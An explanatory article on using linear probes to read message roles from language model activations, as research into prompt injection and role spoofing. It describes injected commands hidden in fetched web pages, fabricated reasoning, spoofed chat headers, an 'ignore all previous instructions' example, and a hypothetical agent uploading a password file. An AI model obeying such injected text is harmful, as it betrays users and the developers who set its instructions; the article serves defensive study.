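# Linear probing of language model activations for message role and speaker identity

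## Message roles, authority and linear probes

A chat model is a language model trained to hold conversations. Its input mixes text from several sources: instructions from the company that runs the service, requests from a user, web pages that a tool has fetched, and the model's own earlier output. Markers in the input give each stretch of text a role, which determines how much authority the text has. Linear probing for message role tests whether these roles can be read from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. Researchers record the activations and train a linear classifier to predict the role of each piece of text from them. Much of the interest comes from prompt injection, in which a model treats text from a low-authority source, such as a web page, as an instruction.

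### One stream of tokens

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. A chat app shows messages in separate speech bubbles, but the model doesn't receive that layout. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, stress that the system prompt, the user's messages, the tool results and the model's own past replies are all in a single string. If a programmer rewrites an earlier reply in that string, the model has no other record of what it wrote.

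OpenAI publishes a short sample of such a string for gpt-oss, its family of models with downloadable weights. The string opens with a special token that marks the start of a message, then the word "system", then a second special token that marks the start of the content. The content names the model as ChatGPT and gives a knowledge cutoff, the date and a setting for high reasoning effort. A third special token closes the message. Two more messages follow in the same format, with the words "developer" and "user" in place of "system". The developer message contains an instruction to always answer in riddles and lists two functions the model may call, one for the user's location and one for the current weather. The user message contains a question about the weather in San Francisco. The string ends with another opening token and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there. If it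 calls the weather function, software runs the function, appends the result as a tool message and starts the model again.

Role tags are the special tokens that open or close a stretch of text in a given role. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes special tokens as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure instead of linguistic content. Users of a hosted model normally cannot produce them, because the provider's software can break a typed lookalike into ordinary tokens. Many reasoning models have a dedicated pair of tags for the reasoning they produce before a reply, while gpt-oss puts that reasoning in an assistant message with a separate "analysis" label.

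Role tags developed without an overall plan. According to Ye and colleagues, people around 2020 typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts because a model trained on written dialogue would then answer a question instead of adding another. With ChatGPT, software began inserting these labels as tags. Tool tags, which mark the results of function calls, came later, followed by reasoning tags.

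A message's role is a label that may not match its speaker, the person or program that produced the words. Developers can send OpenAI's models "assistant" messages that no model wrote. Anthropic's API puts tool results in special blocks inside user messages (He, Chen et al., 2026, *When Context Gets Root*). When one AI agent delegates a task to another, the second agent may receive it as a user message even though a model wrote it.

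### Which text has authority

The instruction hierarchy ranks system instructions above user instructions and gives tool text no authority of its own. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in 2024, in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, as a priority order that developers should train into their models. Their proposal describes several known attacks as cases where a lower-ranking instruction overrides a higher-ranking one, such as when a user persuades a model to ignore its system prompt or a web page hijacks an agent.

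Today's published rule sets are more detailed. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. It ranks a short list of fixed "root" rules first, followed by system messages from OpenAI, messages from the developer who builds on the model, user messages, and default guidelines that context can override. Assistant and tool messages have no authority. He and colleagues group the system and developer levels as one, as shown below.

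| Role | What the text usually is | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| System | Instructions from the model's provider or from a developer | Outranks the user |
| User | Requests from the person using the product | Holds unless a higher instruction conflicts |
| Assistant | The model's earlier replies | None |
| Reasoning | The model's working before a reply | None as an instruction, though the reply relies on it |
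| Tool | Web pages, files, program output | None unless a higher instruction delegates some |

In one of OpenAI's examples, the developer's message tells a model acting as a maths tutor to give a student hints but never the full solution. The student tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. Under the hierarchy, the model should keep giving hints, because the student's message is a user instruction and has less authority than the developer's.

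A message's role does not fully determine the authority of the text in it. Quoted text inside a user message also has no authority, so a user who pastes in an article does not endorse a command buried in it. Tool output is at the bottom of the ranking, but according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, since October 2025 a model may in some cases treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, where this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. OpenAI revised the rules again in December 2025 and August 2026, and its notes on those revisions mention no change to the ranking. Anthropic has a related hierarchy for its Claude models, which it explicitly says is not strict.

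Developers train models to follow these rules, with uneven results. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI collected examples of conflicting messages and trained the gpt-oss models to follow the higher-ranking one. Tests of system-prompt adherence measure how often a model follows the system message when a lower-ranking message conflicts with it. In one test, the system message forbids the phrase "access granted" unless a secret condition holds, and the user tries to get the model to say it anyway. The larger gpt-oss model passed 78% of the time, the smaller one 64%, and OpenAI's proprietary o4-mini 92%.

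*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a wider survey from the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflict scenarios. Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. It averaged 84.6% when a user challenged the system message and 69.6% when the challenge came from tool output, and a model that did well on the first kind of conflict could still do badly on the second. To explain these results, researchers have to look at what happens inside the models between input and output.

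### Layers and activations

A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the vector. Part of that adjustment comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation, which some papers call a hidden state. The smaller gpt-oss model has 24 layers and vectors of 2,880 numbers, so a 1,000-token conversation yields 24,000 activations, or about 69 million numbers.

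In a model built like gpt-oss, the word "weather" starts as the same vector whether it appears in a system message or on a web page. Any later difference has to come from the surrounding text through attention. So if the activation for "weather" shows the word's role, some layer has carried that information over from the role tag or from other words that hint at the role.

### What a linear probe is

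A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains to predict a label from activations, leaving the model itself unchanged. To build one for roles, the researcher runs text through the model, saves the activations at one layer and notes the correct role for each. The probe holds one weight vector $w_k$ and one constant $b_k$ for every role $k$. Given an activation $h$, it multiplies each number in $h$ by the matching weight, sums the results and adds the constant. A standard formula then turns the totals into probabilities:

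$$P(k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot h + b_j)}$$

If the only roles are user and tool, and the total for "user" is 2 higher than the total for "tool", the user role gets a probability of 0.88. Training adjusts the weights until the correct roles get high probabilities, and the researcher then tests the probe on text that was not used in training. A probe for five roles and activations of 2,880 numbers consists of 14,405 numbers. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) uses probes of this type, called role probes. A role score is the probability that a role probe gives to one role for one token.

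A larger neural network would often predict more accurately than a linear probe, but a powerful classifier can compute the answer itself from other information in the activations. Its success is then little evidence of what the model has already computed. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so if it succeeds, the information was already there in a simple form.

The design of transformers, which underlie nearly all chat models, also supports the use of linear probes. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) observe that important parts of a transformer read activations through linear operations, such as the step in attention that copies content from one token to another and the final step that scores possible next tokens. They prove that any feature the model reads this way must occupy the same subspace, a fixed set of directions among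 the activations, in every context, so a linear probe can find it. The theorem does not guarantee that the model reads role, or any other given property, linearly.

Their own experiment shows that a linear probe can score low even when the activations contain the information in another form. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its usual linear output step with a nonlinear one. The nonlinear step got about 95% of answers right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. The linear probe also succeeded in training runs where the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle.

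### Two ways to score a probe

Plain accuracy is misleading when one role is much more common than another, which easily happens when an agent fetches a long web page. Suppose 90 of 100 tokens are tool text and 10 are user text. A useless probe that always predicts "tool" is 90% accurate, while a better one that correctly classifies 81 tool tokens and 8 user tokens is only 89% accurate. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy over the classes, ranks the better probe higher. The useless probe scores 50% (the average of 100% and 0%), and the better one scores 85% (90% and 80%). With five roles, always guessing the same role gives a balanced accuracy of 20%.

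AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score ranks cases. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three successful attacks have role scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three failed attacks have 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the success scores higher in seven of the nine possible success-failure pairs. The AUROC is therefore 7/9, or about 0.78. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving them all would not change the AUROC. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection from internal signals, reports AUROCs between 0.631 and 0.822 for a role score in an exploratory analysis of two open models. These values are better than chance, but a detector that relied on the score alone would make many mistakes.

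### What a probe reading can mean

Even a perfect probe shows only that information can be decoded from the activations, not that the model uses it. The probe learns from labels that the researcher supplies, and its training does not depend on what the model does next. For example, suppose tool text shifts the activations slightly in a direction that no later layer responds to. A probe would use the shift to label tool text almost without error, yet removing the shift would not change the model's replies. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to intervene. They can add a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs (steering), or replace activations from one run with those from another (patching), and then see whether the behaviour changes.

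The other distinction is between misreading the source of a message and reading it correctly but not deferring to the hierarchy. Suppose an agent is summarising a web page, and a hidden line on the page tells it to upload a file of passwords. If the agent uploads the file, it may have internally registered the line as a request from the user, or it may have recognised the line as tool text and followed it anyway. Ye and colleagues point out that the output looks the same in both cases. Misreading calls for a clearer signal of role, but a model that already reads sources correctly needs training in how to handle conflicting instructions. Ye and colleagues hold that misreading is the root of the problem, though other researchers' evidence complicates this claim.

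Success is also ambiguous. An agent that ignores the hidden line may have registered it as tool text, or may only have recognised a request for a password file as a familiar kind of attack, in which case a new kind of attack could still succeed. A reading taken from the activations before the model replies might distinguish these cases, which a benchmark score like those above cannot do. Its usefulness depends on where in the model role information sits, how well it holds up as the context grows, and whether it predicts that the model will follow its higher-ranking instructions.

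## How a role probe is built and checked

A role probe could be trained on ordinary conversations, since the chat format already labels every token, but role tags and writing style coincide in them. User messages tend to be questions and requests, while some models reason in clipped sentences with phrases such as "The user wants". A probe could therefore label nearly every token correctly from style alone. Its accuracy would then not be evidence that the activations encode the tag, and its readings would be hard to interpret for prompt injection, where a web page may be written like a user's request. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by training on text that has no conversational style and putting the same text in every role.

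### The same text in five roles

For each model, Ye and colleagues sample 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from C4 and Dolma3, two large datasets used to pretrain language models. They make five copies of each passage and wrap each copy in a different role's tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool. This gives about 1,250 sequences and 1.28 million tokens. In one snippet, "Beginners BBQ Class!", the word "BBQ" has the same neighbours in all five copies, so any systematic difference between its activations has to come from the tags. A classifier that used only the words, topic and style of a passage would be right 20% of the time, the same as guessing.

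The dataset has only 250 different passages, and tokens from the same passage share most of their context, so the token count overstates how much independent data there is. A fair test therefore has to hold out whole passages, because a probe can more easily classify tokens that are near the ones it was trained on.

Real chat formats also complicate the wrapping because a role tag can include ordinary words as well as special tokens. In gpt-oss, for example, the opening tag for reasoning includes the word "assistant" and the label "analysis". Ye and colleagues count every token that the format requires to open or close a role as part of the tag, including role names and line breaks. They train the probe only on the content between the tags. Otherwise it could score well by recognising the tags themselves, which wouldn't show how a tag changes the text after it.

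Many reasoning models put their reasoning inside the assistant turn, so reasoning and replies share an opening tag. To present a passage as reasoning, Ye and colleagues open the assistant turn, open a reasoning block and insert the passage. To present it as a reply, they also close the reasoning block before inserting the passage. If that block were always empty, the reply would always start the same short distance after the reasoning tag, and the probe could learn the distance instead of the role. To prevent this, they fill the block with random text of varying length and discard the activations for that text.

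The filler pushes the reply further along the sequence than the other copies. Adding matching filler to the start of the other sequences, before the role tag, puts the passages at the same positions in every role. A small difference remains, because the filler is inside the assistant turn for replies but outside the turn for the other roles.

### From activation to role score

Ye and colleagues train a separate multinomial logistic regression, the linear classifier described above, for each layer they study. The second column below shows weighted sums for an invented token. The probe exponentiates each sum and divides the result by the total of all five exponentials, about 13.04.

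| Role | Weighted sum | Exponential | Role score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.09 (Systemness) |
| User | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.57 (Userness) |
| Reasoning | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.08 (CoTness) |
| Assistant | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.05 (Assistantness) |
| Tool | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.21 (Toolness) |

The scores are shares of a fixed total, so they can't move independently. If the sum for "tool" rose from 1.0 to 3.0 and nothing else changed, Userness would fall from 0.57 to 0.24, although the evidence for "user" would be the same. The probe also has no "none of these" option, so text without any role tag still gets five probabilities that add up to 1.

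Training includes a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training passages. Ye and colleagues search over penalty settings from $10^{-4}$ to $10^3$. The setting affects both the accuracy and the size of the scores. A heavy penalty shrinks the weights and pulls every role's score towards 0.2, while a light one lets the scores approach 0 or 1. A Userness of 0.9 from one probe is therefore not necessarily a stronger signal than 0.7 from another.

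The method also needs a model whose activations separate the roles linearly. Ye and colleagues report that user and assistant text separate well in every model they tested, but reasoning does so less often. The smaller gpt-oss model, which they use for most of their detailed experiments, separates the roles unusually well.

### Two acceptance tests

Ye and colleagues accept a probe only if it is accurate on unseen neutral text and also identifies roles in real conversations. They use the conversation test because a probe could pass on neutral text by exploiting some regularity of the artificial dataset. Such a probe would probably fail on real conversations, which it never saw in training.

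The researchers' probes pass both tests. In a short conversation about growing tomatoes, with the correct tags in place, user text averaged 74% Userness, reasoning 85% CoTness and replies 96% Assistantness. For a larger check, the researchers took 200 conversations from two public datasets, kept the human messages and had each of four models write its own replies. User text averaged between 83.6% and 99.7% Userness, depending on the model, and replies between 92.7% and 100% Assistantness. They report a chance level of about 33% for this check, which implies three roles, so the figures may not be comparable with those from the tomato conversation.

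The dialogue test, however, brings back the confound that the neutral text was meant to remove, because tags and style agree in real dialogue. Suppose two probes do equally well on neutral text, but one responds only to the trace left by the tag and the other happens to respond to style as well. In a real conversation, style moves the activations in ways that the neutral passages never did. This may make the tag-only probe less accurate, but it gives the other probe a second cue to the right answer. A researcher who tries several layers, penalties or training sets and keeps whatever passes will therefore tend to end up with probes that respond to style.

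The training data contain no link between style and role, so the probe cannot have learned that clipped sentences go with reasoning. If it responds to them anyway, style and tags must move the model's activations in overlapping directions. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has one internal feature for both. The overlap alone doesn't establish this, because tags and style could move activations in two different directions, with the probe's weights partly aligned with each.

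The dialogue test therefore shows that a probe works outside its training text, but not whether its score follows the tag. Conversations with the wrong tags test this better, and their scores mostly follow style. The model may have confused the roles, or the probe may have stopped detecting tags on text so unlike its training data. To distinguish these explanations, one could wrap real questions, reasoning and replies in every role's tags and train a new probe to predict the tag. If it succeeded on new conversations, the model's activations would still contain the tag in a form that the original probe missed.

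### Control tasks

A probe with thousands of weights may also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much it can memorise. They studied probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these random labels only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

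A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, and the difference between them, its selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network was almost equally accurate on the real task, but it could have achieved this largely by memorising words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Comparing role probes across layers by accuracy alone could likewise favour a less selective layer.

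Selectivity is still a standard check, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends caution about any probe that scores low on it. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task's fixed random labels make it an artificial task, unlike language, that a pure memoriser solves best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its method, which prompts the language model itself to do the labelling, reached 74.48% on a control task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although a separate test had suggested the opposite.

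The original control task is less useful for role probes than it was for parts of speech. Every word in Ye and colleagues' training data appears equally often in all five roles, so memorising words doesn't help. Position is a more plausible shortcut, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control task to test for it. Its probes predict which activations from a model's chain of thought will succeed when patched into another run, and activations from early in the chain succeed more often. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by identifying the position. Another shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position, so that only position remains informative. All 50 of the study's main probes beat this second control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284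 on one model and 0.263 on the other. Researchers could test a role probe with the same two controls, using role labels in place of success and failure.

### Shuffled labels and surface cues

An easier check is to shuffle all the training labels, train the probe again and test it on the true labels. The score should fall to chance. If it doesn't, the procedure has a flaw, such as test data leaking into training. But this check can't detect a shortcut, because shuffling also breaks the link between the shortcut and the label.

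In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both text and images, as it worked through 80 recorded web-browsing tasks. In each task they inserted an attack at one step, as a visible banner on the screenshot, as text in the page's underlying structure or as text in a tool result. They then trained a linear probe to tell attacked steps from clean ones. By the usual standards, the probe was an excellent detector of malicious instructions in banners. Its AUROC was 0.998, fell to 0.492 with shuffled labels, and stayed between 0.994 and 0.998 when the regularisation was varied over five orders of magnitude.

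The researchers then replaced the words on the banner with gibberish of the same length, in the same font, colour and position. The probe again separated these banners from clean screenshots with an AUROC of 0.998. Its AUROC for ranking malicious banners above gibberish ones was 0.489, about the same as guessing. Evidently most of the original score came from the presence of a text banner. The probe may still have some sensitivity to meaning, since it ranked malicious banners above harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.718. The test set had only 20 tasks, though, and the confidence interval around 0.489 runs from 0.327 to 0.647.

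For attacks in the text, the probe's AUROC was 0.705 in the page structure and 0.771 in tool results. A classifier given only four numbers (the step, the number of steps in the task, the prompt length and the change in length from the clean version) scored 1.000 on both. That score is an artefact, because the change in length is zero for every clean step and positive for every attacked one. A real operator would have no clean version to compare with. Still, the score shows that this dataset cannot test whether a probe responds to the meaning of an attack. When Li and colleagues compared attacks with harmless insertions of roughly equal length, the probe scored the harmless text higher more often than the attack.

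Ye and colleagues' design avoids the length problem, since the five copies of a passage have the same content at the same positions. An easy way to confirm this would be to train a baseline classifier on token position alone, which should predict a token's role no better than chance. Ye and colleagues do report similar baselines, using token counts and the size of the activations, in a later experiment that predicts which instruction a model will follow.

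### Removing the effect of length

Where researchers can't equalise length in advance, they can try to subtract its effect. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, did this for a probe that predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests before the model has written any. The data were 444 programming tasks. Longer prompts went with different pass rates, and prompt length alone predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.657. For each of the 2,560 numbers in an activation, Di Cicco fitted a straight line against the prompt length $n$ and kept only what the line did not explain:

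$$\tilde{h}_j = h_j - (\hat{\alpha}_j + \hat{\beta}_j n)$$

The probe's AUROC fell from 0.881 to 0.842, so most of its success did not depend on a linear effect of length. Di Cicco used only training data to fit the lines and to choose the layer and the regularisation. Picking the layer with the best test score would have inflated the result.

The same subtraction would work for a token's position, but it removes only linear effects. It can also remove some information about the system role, because the system message nearly always comes first in real conversations. For role probes it is safer to equalise position in the training data, as Ye and colleagues do.

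Even a probe free of such shortcuts doesn't measure how much a property shapes the activations. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a speech model and recovered the identity of the voice with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the individual speech sounds with 70.3%. They point out that this doesn't show that the voice matters more to the model. They instead predict the activations from a set of known features, then leave one feature out and measure how much worse the prediction gets. Applied to chat models, this method could compare the contributions of role, position and style on one scale, though like an ordinary probe it would not show what the model uses.

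### Testing on datasets left out of training

Researchers often train a probe on a mixture of datasets and test it on new examples from the same mixture. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, shows that this can give misleading results for probes that detect malicious prompts. Fomin combined 18 datasets with 105,000 samples in total. Several datasets contained only malicious samples and several only harmless ones, so a probe could label all the samples from some datasets correctly without learning anything about attacks, for example by detecting the format of a corporate email archive.

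On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in the usual kind of test. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Results on individual datasets could be much worse. In one dataset, a probe caught 98.9% of the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B but none on a small Qwen model. Performance also dropped on some datasets that mixed different kinds of prompts. Of four such datasets, accuracy fell by 25.4 and 18.0 points on two and by less than 3 points on the others.

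A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy using the raw activations, and 96.6% using features another network had extracted from them. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the data or deleting the directions that identify a dataset, but none closed the gap. Deleting those directions made the results slightly worse, apparently because the deleted directions overlap with ones that carry information about attacks.

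*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* cites both Fomin and Li and colleagues to argue that a high detection score does not establish what a probe measures. Their findings apply only partly to role probes. In Ye and colleagues' training data, every passage appears in all five roles, so a passage's source collection does not help predict its role. The probe may still depend on the kind of text it was trained on. A stricter version of the neutral-text test would train the probe on web prose and test it on program code or another language, again with the same text in every role.

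Owain Mogford, a professional AI security tester, independently rebuilt the probes for the smaller gpt-oss model on a single consumer graphics card. The main results pointed in the same direction as the original ones but differed in size. Mogford's main figure for reasoning-style text was about 87% at layer 8, compared with about 67% at layer 12, the layer the original work used. Another researcher replicating the paper warned that details such as the dataset and the text before the passage seemed to affect the results. Differences between conditions measured with one probe are therefore easier to trust than the exact percentages.

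## What the role score responds to: tags, style and stated roles

Ye and colleagues kept the words of a conversation fixed and changed the tags around them. The role probe's scores mostly followed the words, even though its training text differed only in its tags. From this, they claim that the model has one internal feature for both tags and style. The results are similar across several models, but they don't show whether there is one feature or two.

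### One conversation with three sets of tags

In the conversation also used to check the probe, a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes, then whether to grow them indoors or outdoors in Austin, Texas. Before each reply, the model writes a few lines of reasoning in clipped sentences. Ye and colleagues ran the conversation through the model with the correct tags, with no role tags, and with everything, including the reasoning and replies, inside a single pair of user tags. They averaged the role scores at a middle layer over each kind of text.

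| Text and score | Correct tags | No tags | Everything tagged as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's questions: Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Reasoning: CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Replies: Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The score does not depend only on tags. If it did, all three kinds of text would score alike without tags, and the reasoning and the replies would have a Userness near 100% when everything was tagged as user. With everything tagged as user, the reasoning had a Userness of 2% and the replies 1%. The questions' higher Userness in the last column is not clearly an effect of the tag, because the questions were also in user tags in the correct version, where they scored 74%.

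The probe was trained on passages of 1,024 tokens, so it had many examples hundreds of tokens after the opening tag, and distance from the tag is not an obvious explanation. But this is one conversation in one model, and the reasoning in it always comes right after a question. The order of the conversation, as well as the style of each passage, may have helped the model infer who was speaking.

### Wrong tags in four models

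The larger test reuses the 200 conversations from the probe check and the same four open-weight models: the two gpt-oss models, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Ye and colleagues scored the conversations once with the correct tags and once with everything inside tool tags. The second version resembles what happens when an agent fetches a web page containing text written like a user's request.

If a model's tags determined the score, switching from correct tags to tool tags would lower Userness and Assistantness to about 0% and raise Toolness to about 100%. Each table cell gives the score with correct tags, then with tool tags.

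| Model | User text: Userness | User text: Toolness | Replies: Assistantness | Replies: Toolness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% → 87.6% | 0.0% → 9.3% | 96.8% → 85.1% | 0.1% → 12.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% → 85.2% | 3.8% → 10.1% | 100.0% → 93.4% | 0.0% → 4.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% → 78.7% | 5.3% → 18.2% | 99.8% → 97.6% | 0.1% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% → 75.7% | 4.1% → 19.5% | 92.7% → 90.4% | 0.5% → 7.2% |

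User text kept a Userness of 76% to 88% under tool tags, and replies kept an Assistantness of 85% to 98%. The researchers report that style also dominates at other layers.

The tags had some effect, since Toolness rose in all eight comparisons. The effect may be larger than it looks, because probabilities close to 100% change little even when the probe's weighted sums change a lot. For a hypothetical token with exactly the average scores of user text in gpt-oss-20b, Toolness under user tags is below 0.05%, so the probe's weighted sum for "user" is at least 7.6 higher than its sum for "tool". Under tool tags, the gap is ln(87.6/9.3), or about 2.2. Changing the tags removes more than two thirds of the gap but lowers Userness by only 12 points. By the same calculation, the gap for Qwen3 falls from 3.0 to 1.4. These numbers are only illustrative, because real tokens vary a lot around the averages.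 Still, Userness could stay high under tool tags even if the tags substantially affected the activations.

The averages also don't show how individual tokens score. An average Userness of 87.6% could mean that nearly every token scores about 88%, or that seven in eight score near 100% and the rest near zero. In the second case, the score would match the tag on some tokens but not on others.

Style affected the score less in a more realistic setting. Ye and colleagues measured 100 cases in which an agent fetched a web page containing a command written as if by the user. The command averaged 51.1% Userness and 32.5% Toolness, with both the tag and the surrounding text indicating tool output. Fabricated reasoning on the same pages still scored 84.1% CoTness. The difference may be because user messages have no uniform style, as the researchers note, while the reasoning of these models is easy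 to recognise.

### What counts as style

In the four-model test, "style" covers everything that distinguishes one kind of text from another, including its meaning. To find out which features matter, Ye and colleagues took fabricated reasoning that they had placed in user messages and told another language model to change one feature at a time while keeping the argument. The unchanged text averaged 79% CoTness in gpt-oss-20b. Replacing first-person pronouns such as "we" lowered this to 75%, and replacing the phrase "The user" lowered it to 65%. Turning the clipped fragments into ordinary sentences had the largest effect of any single change, lowering CoTness to 42%. A full rewrite lowered it to 20%, or 29% in their main analysis.

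The unchanged imitation scored higher than the model's own reasoning, which had the correct tags but averaged 68% in the same conversations. The researchers attribute this to the imitation using typical phrases and fragments more often than real reasoning does.

One of these cues is a by-product of the chat format. In gpt-oss, reasoning follows a tag with no space before the first word. The tokenizer has separate tokens for "The" with and without a leading space, so the spaceless token is common at the start of reasoning and rare in the middle of a sentence. Unlike the version with a space, it strongly raises CoTness by itself. This kind of cue is part of the text, but the model probably learned it from the placement of the tags.

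After the full rewrite, the text's Userness rose from 3% to 63%. The user tag may dominate the score once the competing style is gone, or plain prose may sound more like a user than like a model reasoning. Separating these explanations would require scoring the rewritten text without tags or inside tool tags.

### Stated roles

A writer can also state who is speaking. Ye and colleagues hid the same command in Wikipedia pages that an agent running on gpt-oss-20b fetched with a tool, and varied only the words and symbols around it. Of these 212 framings, 73 stated in plain words where the command came from, 42 borrowed message headers from other models' chat formats, 67 were small variations on such formats, and 30 were controls with no indication of a role. The researchers then averaged Userness over only the command's tokens.

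The command had the same wording every time and always arrived as tool text, so neither its style nor its role tag can explain differences in its score. Framings that named the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness, while those that named a tool tended to score low. The five highest-scoring framings all imitate chat formatting instead of stating the role in a sentence, but the researchers report that the pattern holds across types of framing.

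A stated role can affect the command through attention, just as a real tag does, and in many chat formats the role name inside a real tag is also an ordinary word. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that a model could always identify the role correctly by finding the last special token that opens a message and reading the role name after it. They prove that a two-layer transformer can do this. However, a model that accepts anything resembling an opening marker, or one that relies on style, would do equally well on ordinary training data, because imitations rarely occur there. Training on such data therefore does little to favor the reliable rule.

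Edelman and colleagues also tested which cues models follow when asked directly. They gave each model a conversation, picked out a few words and asked whether the message containing them was a tool result. To test misleading content, they merged several real messages into one, so that part of it sounded like a different role. To test misleading structure, they filled the messages with random web text, which has no typical role, and added imitation markers. Many models made both kinds of mistake, but in different proportions. Imitation markers fooled Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with imitation markers.

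These are answers to a question rather than readings from activations, and a model may use other cues when working on a task. Still, style may not dominate in every chat model as it does in four open models of moderate size.

### One feature or two

Ye and colleagues describe the single feature as roughly "this is my reasoning". A probe could give the same readings if the model had two separate features instead, as a small example shows.

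Suppose activations had only two coordinates. A reasoning tag shifts them by (1, 0), and reasoning style shifts them by (0.6, 0.8). A probe trained on neutral text, where only the tag varies, learns the direction (1, 0). The tag adds 1 to the probe's weighted sum and style adds 0.6, so style raises CoTness even without a tag. An imitation with twice as much of the style shifts activations by (1.2, 1.6) and adds 1.2 to the sum, more than the tag does. A later layer could still tell the two apart by using the second coordinate, which style increases and the tag leaves unchanged.

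A model like this would reproduce the main results above while keeping tags and style separate. Ye and colleagues nearly concede this in a footnote that qualifies their claim as "same up to overlapping linear projections". The two shifts in the example also have overlapping projections on the probe's direction, even though they are different features. The footnote therefore describes what the experiments measured, while the main text claims more than that.

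Their better argument is that tags, imitated style and stated roles all raise the score of the matching role, which they take as a sign that the probe captures a stable representation of role. This agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. In a space of 2,880 dimensions, two random directions typically have an overlap of only about 0.02, compared with 0.6 in the example, and a random overlap would lower the score as often as raise it. The activations almost certainly have some component that all these cues share. Training would plausibly produce such a component, since tags and style nearly always agree in real conversations.

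But cues that share a component can also have separate ones. If we add a third coordinate to the example and a stated role shifts the activations by (0.5, 0, 0.87), the probe responds to all three cues through the first coordinate, even though the second and third coordinates each change with only one cue. The cues appear to agree because the same probe measures all of them, and it can't detect differences outside the directions it reads.

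There is some evidence of such differences in gpt-oss-20b. Mogford compared the activations for fabricated reasoning with those for the same argument in plainer language, and found that about 95% of the difference was outside the probe's role directions. That 95% could include a separate "sounds like reasoning" feature, but the comparison doesn't show that one exists, because rewriting a passage changes its words and grammar, and many of the resulting differences have nothing to do with role. In the discussion of the replication, Charles Ye described the probe's directions as downstream measurements of the role feature, so the authors themselves don't treat the feature and the direction the probe finds as the same thing.

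Both descriptions could also be true at different points in the same model. Edelman and colleagues construct a small transformer by hand in which two separate cues feed a single score. One cue is content. Each word $x$ gets a value that depends on how much more often it occurs in user messages than in tool messages:

$$\ell(x) = \log \frac{D_u(x)}{D_t(x)}$$

Here $D_u(x)$ and $D_t(x)$ are the word's probabilities in the two kinds of message. The average of these values over nearby words is the content score $C$. The other cue, $r$, comes from the role name and is +1 for "user" and −1 for "tool". Leaving out the attention weights, the transformer combines them as

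$$z = (1-w)\,C + w\,r$$

and treats the message as user text if $z$ is positive. Suppose a tool message consists of words that are each about seven times as common in user messages, so that $C$ is about 2. If $w$ is 0.5, then $z$ is +0.5 and the transformer gets the role wrong. If $w$ is 0.8, then $z$ is −0.4 and it gets the role right. The transformer stores $C$ and $r$ in different coordinates, then adds them into one number. A researcher who looked only at $z$ would find a single role feature, while one who looked at the stored values would find two. The construction shows that this arrangement is possible, and the researchers don't prove that training leads to it.

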